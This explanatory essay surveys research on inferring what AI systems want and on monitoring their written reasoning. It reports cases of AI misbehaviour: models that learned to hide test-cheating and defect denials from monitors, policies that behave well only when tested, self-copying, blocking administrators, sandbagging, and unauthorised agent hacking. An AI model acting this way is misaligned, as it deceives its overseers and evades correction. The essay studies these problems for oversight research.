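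The reversed explanation shows why. Suppose one reward function scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 100, and the assistant achieves 70, so its regret is 30. If the person's values are exactly the opposite, the best outcome was the one that scored 0, and the assistant's regret is 70. The two regrets always add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more. The person's behaviour is compatible with both sets of values, so it can't rule out the worse case, but the theorem doesn't show that the worse case is likely.

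### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists often handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any such program also determines the agent's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The degenerate explanations are almost that short, because they add only a few lines to the description of the policy.

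A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer, because it has to specify which of their choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, people will pay more for something after thinking about an irrelevant high number, such as the last digits of their social security number. A full account of their planner would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

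Suppose a policy takes a million bits to describe, a degenerate explanation adds 100 bits, and a sensible one adds 5,000. If each extra bit makes an explanation half as likely, the observer should consider the degenerate one 2^4,900 times as likely as the sensible one. The reversed explanation is about as long as the sensible one, because it adds little more than two minus signs. Which of these two is slightly shorter depends on the programming language.

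Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is weaker on sensible explanations than on degenerate ones. They conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, mainly because human biases are complicated and people often disagree about what is rational. This may not be true of every machine. The shortest description of a chess program's moves might well be that it looks ahead and tries to win. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the degenerate ones, but the observer still couldn't use simplicity to choose it over them.

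### Assumptions that make inference possible

An observer can rule out most of these explanations by making a few assumptions. One is that the agent usually does better than chance at getting what it wants. This excludes the planner that ignores rewards and the two that seek the least reward. It doesn't exclude an agent that values doing exactly what it does, because that agent succeeds perfectly. To exclude it, the observer could also assume that the agent values outcomes, such as reaching a place, rather than its own actions. That would leave the earlier question of whether the agent wants A as a means or an end, which the observer can settle by watching what the agent does when a road is blocked.

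No amount of behaviour can confirm these extra assumptions, because the explanations they exclude fit the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be. They call the assumptions "normative" because they include a view of what counts as acting rationally.

People make such assumptions every day when they judge what others want or call someone irrational, and they often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. The infants in Liu and Spelke's experiment may already have had one of these assumptions, because they expected an agent to act efficiently even though it had never done so.

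The assumptions also have to be accurate. Many methods assume that people's mistakes are random, so someone who keeps making the same mistake seems to want the result. A weak chess player who loses every game would appear to be trying to lose. Some methods infer a person's particular weaknesses along with their values. Elhadad's method, which learns how agents plan from cases where their goals are known, helps only if they plan the same way when their goals are unknown.

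All of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wants to predict what the agent will do doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters when someone wants to help the agent get what it wants, or when the agent's planner might change. Suppose an upgrade makes an AI better at planning but doesn't change its values. The AI would keep going to A if it had been going there because it valued A, but would stop if it had been going there by mistake.

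### Does it help to know how an AI was built?

Developers know much more about an AI than its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show how this extra knowledge could help. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think she is probably winning. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites here, but either would explain the call.

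If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the question. One version of the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above 50 per cent, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below 50 per cent. But reading the code only helps if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. The problem is harder in a neural network, which has billions of numbers and no labels.

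In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained another program to use the numbers in each network to identify which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many ways a network can implement the same goal.

This is weak evidence that a network's goal can't be found inside it. The program was given only the network's raw numbers, not what the network did with them when it ran. Someone who gave each network examples from both tasks could probably have told which task it had learned. Still, the result suggests that developers can't expect to read a network's goal directly from its raw numbers.

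Knowing how an AI was trained helps rule out some explanations of its behaviour more than others. If training repeatedly strengthened whatever earned a high score, it would be a strange coincidence for the AI to want low scores and be incompetent at getting them. The training history is therefore a good reason to reject the reversed explanation, which the AI's behaviour alone can't provide.

Knowing the training score helps less with telling means from ends. If the road out of A was always open during training, an AI that wanted A for its own sake and one that wanted only to reach the end would both have scored 10 every time. Training would not have favoured either, so developers can't tell from the score which one they have. They could block the road in some training runs, but they would have to think of it first, and do the same for everything else the AI might come to want for its own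 sake.

### Is there a goal to find?

Armstrong and Mindermann write as if an agent has a true reward function, even if behaviour can't reveal it. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is always one to find. They argue that nobody can objectively measure how far an agent is directed towards a goal, because the answer depends partly on how the observer describes the agent, its goal and its surroundings.

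Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise a 2024 definition, under which an agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that the goal helps predict its behaviour. In a common example, a mouse in a maze wants cheese if it reliably moves towards the cheese. But if there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a strategy for getting cheese as any other. The 2024 definition therefore gives a score of zero to any goal the agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting a goal also depends on how the observer models the situation.

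Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how precisely an observer should describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now or just relief from hunger. It might be looking for something yellow without knowing that it is looking for cheese. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within an hour. They see no general way to choose between a goal and a slightly more detailed version of it.

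An agent might not represent its goal at all. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task regardless of the destination. They suggest that researchers study how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, instead of trying to detect goals. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful, as long as researchers are open about the assumptions behind them.

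Anyone could check the answers to many of the questions about the mouse. Replacing the cheese with yellow wax would show whether the mouse only wants something yellow, and feeding it first would show whether it only wants relief from hunger. These tests work like blocking the road out of A. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is more convincing when two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann would say one of them might still be wrong, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard would say both could be valid.

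People deciding whether to trust an AI don't always have to settle that dispute. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that might try to block its administrators' access to the server it runs on. The administrators need to know whether and when it will do this. They can use either of two accounts of the model's goal if both lead to the same prediction in every situation. If the predictions differ in some situation, the administrators have a reason to test the model there.

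## Can more tests in more situations settle what an AI wants?

Developers who want to know what an AI wants have an advantage over anyone who studies people or animals, because they can copy the AI, reset each copy to the same starting point and put it in situations they choose. A person who has seen a barrier disappear will remember it the next time, but a developer can run the same scene on a thousand fresh copies, changing one detail each time.

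Repeating a test reduces uncertainty about how often an AI takes a certain action. If it takes the action in 60 out of 100 runs, its true rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent, and 10,000 runs would narrow that to between 59 and 61. But if two accounts of the AI's goal both predict a rate of 60 per cent, more runs won't show which is right. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity "experimental" because a different experiment might settle it. For example, blocking a road can show whether an agent wants to reach a place for its own sake or as a means to something else.

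Amin and Singh call ambiguity "representational" if no experiment can remove it. Apart from the harmless choice of units, the only such ambiguity is that the agent might value everything equally. They don't require a method to recognise such an agent, which seems reasonable for an AI that keeps getting things done. Testers who have to choose environments from a fixed list instead of designing them freely can still do fairly well by always picking the one that should rule out the most remaining explanations.

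### Giving an agent what it seems to want

One way to test whether an agent has a suspected aim is to achieve that aim by other means and see whether the agent still acts the same way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for it if that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but would no longer want to if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

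The definition separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it, even if he knew that he would.

Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on behaviour, in which the tester fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. They prove the two versions agree if the agent does the best it can in every altered situation and departs from its default behaviour only when it gains from it. The tester doesn't need to know the agent's values in advance.

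An agent also intends the means to its goals. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and avoid being switched off. If the tester hands it the beans, it skips that step, which shows that it was getting beans on purpose but not whether it wanted them for their own sake. To find that out, the tester has to supply the coffee and see whether the robot still goes for beans. If it does, it wants them for some other reason.

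An AI might gather computing power and say it needs it to design a medicine. Developers could test this claim by giving the AI the finished design. If it then stopped gathering computing power, the medicine was probably its reason. If it carried on, the medicine was not its only reason, but it might still want the computing power only as a means to some other goal, because computing power is useful for almost any goal.

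An agent may also have several reasons that would each be enough. Suppose the AI would gather computing power for the medicine alone, or for a weather forecast alone. If it is given one, it will still gather computing power for the other, so a tester who tried them one at a time would wrongly conclude that it wanted neither. Ward and colleagues therefore base their full definition on the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make the action unnecessary. With ten suspected aims there are 1,023 sets to try, and they accept that checking every set is infeasible in practice.

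They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did go for the coin.

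Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 had been trying to get the user medical help.

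Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or it may have known all along and given more weight to avoiding harm after the mention. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee one outcome, that the user knew how to make C-4, but it also gave GPT-4 new information. To interpret the change in behaviour, a tester has to know how the agent understood the situation before and after.

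### Choosing where to look

Tests in one environment can miss something the agent cares about, however many there are. Suppose every route through a maze crosses exactly two wet squares. The agent's choice of route can't show how much it minds getting wet, but a maze with a dry route could. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous, and that a second environment can remove some of the ambiguity if it makes new comparisons possible.

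They tested the idea by teaching a program a reward function that was the same in 50 small grids with different layouts, 10 of which they held back. Their method first chose the grids that exposed the most new information about the reward function, then the most informative examples within them. After that, the program lost no reward in the grids it had never seen, and almost none in a second set of mazes, which contained lava.

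Choosing examples carefully mattered more than using a wider variety of grids. When the examples were demonstrations, the ones the method chose covered an average of 4.3 grids. The same number of randomly chosen demonstrations covered 5.2, but a program that learned from them did worse in new grids.

This is encouraging for testers, but the teacher in these experiments already knew the reward function and wanted the program to learn it. Developers who test an unfamiliar AI don't know which differences to look for. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a case closer to theirs, in which the learner chooses each new environment to identify an expert's reward function as quickly as possible. But the expert still demonstrates what they really want.

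Larian and colleagues also found that, of the kinds of feedback they compared, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function the most when only five pieces of feedback were available. Comparisons between pairs of trajectories did better with unlimited feedback, because a demonstration doesn't show how the agent ranks the paths it rejected. Developers could ask an AI to rank those paths, but they would have to trust its answers.

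### When nobody knows how the AI thinks the world works

Even someone who knows exactly what an AI values may be unable to predict what it will do when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this in a case that otherwise strongly favours the observer. The observer knows how much the AI values each outcome. The AI always takes the action it expects to work best, and it correctly predicts what each action does in the situations where people have watched it. But the observer can't see the rest of the AI's model of the world, including what it thinks would happen if conditions were different.

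In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, say a tablet and an injection. Out of every 100 patients, 40 have blood pressure at a certain level. All 40 recover with the injection, but only 20 recover with the tablet. Of the other 60 patients, 20 recover with either treatment. The injection therefore works for 60 patients in 100 and the tablet for 40, so the AI prefers the injection.

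Now suppose doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. The drug makes no difference to the 40 patients who were already at it. Nobody has seen how the other 60 would respond, so the AI could believe anything about them. The table shows two models of the world that fit all the observations equally well.

| Treatment | Recoveries per 100 without the second drug | Expected with the drug, one model | Expected with the drug, another model |
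|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Injection | 60 | 80 | 40 |

An AI with one model would choose the injection, and an AI with the other would choose the tablet.

The observer can still set limits on what the AI believes. With the second drug, the AI must expect at least 40 recoveries from the injection. It can expect at most 80 from the tablet, if it thinks all of the other 60 patients would recover. It might therefore think the injection is up to 40 percentage points worse than the tablet. By the same reasoning, it might think the tablet is up to 80 points worse, if it expects only 20 recoveries from the tablet and 100 from the injection.

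Bellot and colleagues write these two bounds as −0.4 and −0.8. A bound above zero would mean one treatment was better whatever the AI believed about the other 60 patients, so the observer could rule out the alternative. Since both are negative, the AI could choose either treatment. Watching another million patients without the second drug wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact recovery rates.

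Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if only one action remains. If the AI is choosing between two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent. With ten treatments, it could be very useful to know that the AI would never choose the most dangerous one, even if the other nine remained possible.

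Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out an action when the change sets something, such as blood pressure, to a known value. Some other action must do better even if the observer assumes the worst about that action and the best about the one being ruled out. If no action does, there are always two models that fit the AI's behaviour but lead to different choices.

The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common. Suppose 80 patients in 100 had that blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them as before. The AI would expect at least 80 recoveries from the injection and at most 60 from the tablet (40 of those 80 patients and all of the other 20). The observer could then rule out the tablet. With these recovery rates, the observer can do this whenever more than two thirds of patients have that blood pressure.

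A trial with the second drug would settle the question directly. When a new situation changes several things at once, it also helps to have watched the AI when only some of them changed. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer can't rule out any action, however much past behaviour they have seen. Better information about the change helps only a little here. If the AI moves to older patients, 90 per cent of whom have that blood pressure, the bounds are −0.55 and −1, and both treatments remain possible.

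The observer's task is even harder if the AI's values are uncertain. Suppose the AI cares about its own definition of recovery, and at least 90 per cent of the patients whom doctors count as recovered meet that definition. With the second drug, the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the two definitions are related, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the AI's past behaviour doesn't help the observer predict its choice.

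Even in situations where people have observed the AI, its behaviour doesn't reveal some of its beliefs. On one definition, an AI intends to treat a patient fairly if it believes the result would have been just as good had the patient belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with that belief and also with very different ones.

Testers may be able to learn how an AI thinks the world works if they can choose its goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at many multi-step goals, its choices reveal an accurate model of its environment. The tester gives the agent a series of either-or goals and notes which alternative it pursues. For example, a robot might have to bet on whether a stiff door will open at least seven times in ten attempts. Its bet shows whether it thinks the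 door opens more than about 65 per cent of the time.

A tester can learn how an agent's environment works from the agent's choices, even if the agent isn't very good at achieving its goals. Suppose the agent can handle goals of up to 101 steps and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, the tester could estimate that probability to within 10 percentage points. But the choices of an agent that can pursue only immediate results may reveal nothing about how its environment works.

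This is consistent with the medical example, because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything relevant and that the environment never changes. In the example, unseen differences between patients affect both their blood pressure and their recovery. If the AI believed there were no such differences, it would treat the 40 patients as representative of the other 60. It would then expect the injection to work for everyone and the tablet for half, and the observer could predict its choice.

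The method also requires the AI to pursue the goals the tester gives it, which developers can't assume if they worry that it is only pretending to follow instructions.

### When the AI can tell a test from real use

Developers learn little from a test if the AI behaves differently in real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls an AI evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on anything that carries information about whether it is in a test. An AI may fit this definition just by relying on a feature that happens to be more common in tests than in real use, without thinking about tests or planning to deceive anyone.

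Santos-Grueiro makes three assumptions:

- Testers see the AI in only a limited set of situations.
- The AI could have a policy that depends on signs of a test.
- At least two possible policies match in every test situation but differ in some other situation.

So no test in that set can show which of the two policies the AI has. If the AI passes, developers learn only that its policy behaves well in those tests, and a policy that does so may still behave badly elsewhere.

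The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption. If two policies match in every test, tests can't separate them, even if the AI can't recognise a test. Evaluation awareness makes the assumption much more believable. It would be a strange coincidence for an AI that couldn't recognise tests to behave well in thousands of varied ones and badly almost everywhere else, but an AI that could recognise them would only need to follow one rule, which is to behave well only when tested.

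In Santos-Grueiro's simulation, agents cross a grid with deadly squares of lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails beside a bridge. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes the safe route if it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut if it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the other 0.008 per cent. In simulated real use, where guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.024 per cent of runs and the other in 48.4 per cent. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to follow one policy when its instructions announced a test and another when they announced real use. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a policy, but not how often it does.

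### Better tests and a look inside

Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests are still indispensable. They can find real faults, whatever the AI's goals are. A clean record is also evidence that the AI is unlikely to fail often under the same conditions. For example, after 300 independent runs without a failure, developers can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below 1 per cent, but they can't assume that it is equally low under other conditions.

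Making tests more like real use weakens the assumption that the AI can tell the two apart. If only 50 of the 1,000 test layouts had lacked guardrails, the agent that relied on guardrails would probably have failed in about 48 of those 50. But the developers would have had to realise that guardrails mattered. With a language model, the feature that distinguishes a test from real use might be the wording of a request, its format or the conversation history.

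Santos-Grueiro gives a limit on how differently an AI can behave in tests and in use:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information about whether it is a test)

The difference between an AI's behaviour in tests and in use is the largest gap between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability in use. An AI that can correctly guess whether it is in a test 54 times out of 100 has about 0.005 bits of information about which situation it is in, so the gap can be at most 10 percentage points. To lower that limit to 1 point, developers would have to cut the information to 0.00005 bits. Over a million uses, a 1-point gap could mean 10,000 harmful actions.

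The actions available to an AI may also reveal that it is being tested. If it gets a real chance to copy itself to an outside server only when deployed, it can behave well everywhere else and still take that chance. Developers could include a fake chance in their tests, but it would have to be convincing.

Evidence about an AI's internal states can distinguish two policies that behave the same in every test, as long as those states differ in at least one test. An agent that relies on guardrails has to register them and let them affect its choice of route, even in a test where it chooses the safe route. Developers who could see this happening wouldn't need to test the agent without guardrails to discover the problem. Santos-Grueiro's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only evidence from behaviour.

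But two harmless networks can also differ inside, so developers have to know which differences would lead to bad behaviour. One way to check is to suppress whatever seems to represent the guardrails while the agent is in a test. If the agent then took the shortcut, they would have good evidence that its safe behaviour depended on what they had suppressed. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can do this reliably for large models, and considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a superficial rule.

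Armstrong and Mindermann proved that developers can't distinguish an AI's values from the way it plans by its behaviour alone, even if they see its behaviour in every possible situation. Internal evidence may also help with this. For language models, an easier source of extra evidence is the reasoning they write out before they act, as long as it reflects what leads to their choices.

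## How much does readable intent cost in language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing text and using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Many agents first write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, which an observer can read alongside the actions. Suppose an agent asked to repair a program deletes a test the program keeps failing. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the test was faulty or the agent wanted to hide its failure, but the reasoning before it may.

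A language model can often make its goal clearer by writing more before it acts, much as a robot can by taking a longer path. The extra writing takes time and computing power.

### What the reasoning adds to the actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. The monitor is usually another language model, so the result depends on the monitor as well as the agent. OpenAI built 13 evaluations spanning 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only the agent's actions and final outputs.

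The evaluations are of three kinds. In an intervention evaluation, the testers change one thing, for example by adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can identify why the agent's behaviour changed. In a process evaluation, they use tasks with only a few valid solutions, such as a problem that requires one of certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can identify which steps the agent took. In an outcome-property evaluation, they measure a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

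*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same score as OpenAI and gives it as a simple product:

score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that catches 80 of 100 cheats and clears 90 of 100 honest answers scores 0.72. One that flags every answer catches every cheat but scores 0, and one that flags answers by coin toss scores 0.25.

Intervention evaluations also need runs without the intervention, because an agent might have given the hinted answer anyway. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes running each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. Suppose the agent gives the hinted answer 24 times with the hint and 6 times without. The hint then accounts for about 18 of the 24 answers, and the monitor can't be expected to find signs of it in the other 6.

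With so few runs, chance can look like an effect. In a test of whether a model deliberately underperforms, monitorability seemed to fall late in training because the model had by then mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, so the monitor was checking ordinary mistakes for intent. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of every 30 runs to decide whether the change had an effect and the other 12 to calculate the score.

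OpenAI found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. But monitorability was very low in a task designed to show whether a model was reasoning about how to please the user. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also made monitoring easier. The model's reasoning about the follow-up was more informative to the monitor than its reply, which is weak evidence because the model loses almost nothing by denying everything.

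Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI has said its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but the system wasn't running at the time.

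### The monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation for each piece of text it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. To see how much this matters, OpenAI trained a family of models, with the largest using about 100 times as much computing power in initial training as the smallest. It then gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, and tested them at several levels of reasoning effort.

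A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and the lost capability that come with choosing the smaller model. It says developers would give up a little capability for far more monitorability.

An invented example shows how the two parts fit together. Suppose a large model solves 70 of 100 problems, writing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on each. A smaller model needs a fifth as much computation per token and solves 68 problems, but writes 8,000 tokens on each. Switching to the smaller model raises the computing bill by 60 per cent and loses 2 problems. For the same money, the large model could have written 1,600 tokens per problem and might have solved 72, in which case the switch would lose 4 problems at equal spending.

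OpenAI trained each model only once, and the results for its medium-sized model noticeably didn't fit the pattern of the others, so some of the pattern may be due to chance. The test questions also resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off could be different in unfamiliar work. It could also be different where people have to wait while a small model writes at length.

An earlier paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024), found that training a model to write solutions that others could check sacrificed some accuracy. The experiment used school mathematics problems and three kinds of model. A small "verifier" learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A "helpful prover" earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky prover" earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

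During training, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. But the helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions became harder to check. Accuracy and ease of checking can conflict because the helpful prover gets no reward for a correct solution that its verifier can't follow, which discourages methods that would work but are hard to explain.

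### Training for clearer reasoning

More recent work suggests that the loss of accuracy can sometimes be avoided. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. To measure this, they have the model attempt the same task several times, then compare how probable each output is after its own reasoning with its average probability after the reasoning from all the attempts.

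Suppose one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average of the four is 0.4, so the output's own reasoning doubles its probability, which amounts to one bit of information. The actual reward also divides this by the length of the output, and the training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. The training also penalises the model if the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs, which discourages it from giving its words a private meaning.

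For their first test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly, then tried to make its reasoning easier to monitor again. Their measure combines two ratings from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025): legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to produce the same output. On a scale from 0 to 4, shortening the reasoning lowered the score on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48.

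The new training recovered 56 per cent of the lost monitorability and reversed about 20 per cent of the reduction in length. Accuracy had fallen from 50.4 to 44.3 per cent when the reasoning was shortened, and it rose to 46.6 per cent after the new training. On competition mathematics, the training recovered only 24 per cent of the lost monitorability and reversed more than a quarter of the reduction in length. The drawback here was longer reasoning, with no loss of accuracy.

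A model that is already readable may gain less from this training. When Anwar and colleagues applied it to the original GPT-OSS-120B, the model's reasoning on the science questions grew from an average of 71 sentences to 115, while its accuracy barely changed. The share of responses whose reasoning contained at least one passage that clearly shifted the probability of the final answer rose from 41.9 to 45.5 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

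Two other experiments began with models that had learned to hide what they were doing. One model wrote programs that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, and had learned to keep this out of its reasoning. The other, a customer-support model, denied product defects and had learned to obscure its reasoning just from reading documents about a monitor and the threat of being shut down.

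| Model | Average length of reasoning, in tokens | Correct programs, or replies that disclosed a defect | Cheating or lying that the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before training | 53 | 11% | 1% |
| Coding, after training | 237 | 49% | 37% |
| Coding, rewarded only for longer reasoning | 233 | 27% | 4% |
| Customer support, before training | 124 | 17% | 40% |
| Customer support, after training | 122 | 75% | 93% |

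The coding model's reasoning became more than four times as long. The extra length explains little of the improvement, because a model trained only to write more was almost as hard to catch as before. The customer-support model became much easier to read without writing more. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the coding model's remaining cheats.

The training also changed what the models did. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", in which a model behaves as before but shows its strategy, from "replacement", in which its reasoning and behaviour both change. Most of the improvement in the coding model's programs came from replacement. This is good for its users, but it means the training did not simply expose the intentions the model started with.

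Without the penalty for changing what the reasoning leads to, the monitor caught 55 per cent of the coding model's cheats, but it also wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the honest programs instead of 4 per cent, and only 21 per cent of all programs were correct. This version would still get a higher OpenAI score than the one in the table (about 0.44 against 0.36), because the score doesn't count the work a model fails to do. Anyone who uses the score to decide what to train should measure ability separately.

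Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown that the gains survive further training or a determined attempt to evade the monitor. Their method would also take a lot of computation to extend to agents that take many steps, because it would have to sample and score many alternative continuations.

### Can a weaker model follow a stronger one?

Developers would like cheap, trusted models to monitor more capable ones, which works only if the weaker model can follow the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They asked a much smaller model to finish a problem from the first part of a solution, then repeated this with more and more of the solution to see how much each stretch of reasoning helped.

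More accurate models tended to be less helpful to the small models, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81 per cent, but came 11th out of 12 for how well the small models could use its reasoning. One clear exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which shared third place for accuracy and came first for helpfulness. Its solutions were among the longest, and longer reasoning generally helped the small models more.

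Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether solutions were correct, and measured the accuracy of the judgements by F1 score. When another model had planted the errors in mathematics solutions, a small monitor scored 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and 0.93 on Kimi-K2's. On mistakes those two models had made themselves, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.80. A test with planted errors would therefore have made GPT-OSS-120B seem much easier to supervise than it was.

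On graduate-level science questions, the helpfulness of the reasoning no longer predicted the monitor's success once the researchers accounted for length. This is probably because a small model can check a line of algebra but lacks the knowledge to check some scientific facts. The results are correlations, so they don't show that training a model to help weaker ones would make it easier to monitor.

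### Is the reasoning written for the reader?

Reasoning can be easy to follow and still misrepresent why an agent acted. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, while the words reveal little about what it is computing. Or it may hide information in its choice or order of words (steganography).

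Each problem needs a different test. To catch a justification written after the answer was chosen, testers can plant a cue that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. To find out whether the model depends on its written reasoning, they can alter the reasoning and see whether performance drops. To look for information hidden in the wording, they can reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, since a model that relied on the exact wording should then do worse.

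Guan and colleagues reply that reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be useful. A model that multiplies two long numbers may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor can fill in that step and still follow the calculation. They therefore care about an omission only if it stops the monitor from predicting what it needs to predict.

There is also reason to trust a model's reasoning more than an ordinary announcement, because the model often needs that reasoning to reach the answer, and writing a false account could make it worse at the task. OpenAI adds that its training rewards whatever reasoning leads to good answers and doesn't punish the model for what it writes there, which leaves it less reason to write for an audience. These protections are fragile, since one of the two models that learned to hide their conduct had trained against a monitor and the other had only read about one.

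For a while, there was good evidence that models would struggle to disguise their reasoning even if they tried. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task included an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. The models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. They often noticed that they were failing but still did not comply. Longer reasoning made compliance harder.

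That evidence was soon out of date. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, complied with such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card, which describes its tests of the model, reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decrease appeared at most output lengths, so shorter answers don't fully explain it.

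Davies and Bearman also report that Astra can do far more tasks without writing out its reasoning. This weakens the main argument for trusting the reasoning it does write, because a model that can do a task without written reasoning can write misleading reasoning with little loss. Press reports suggest that Astra's design lets it do more thinking internally, though OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this.

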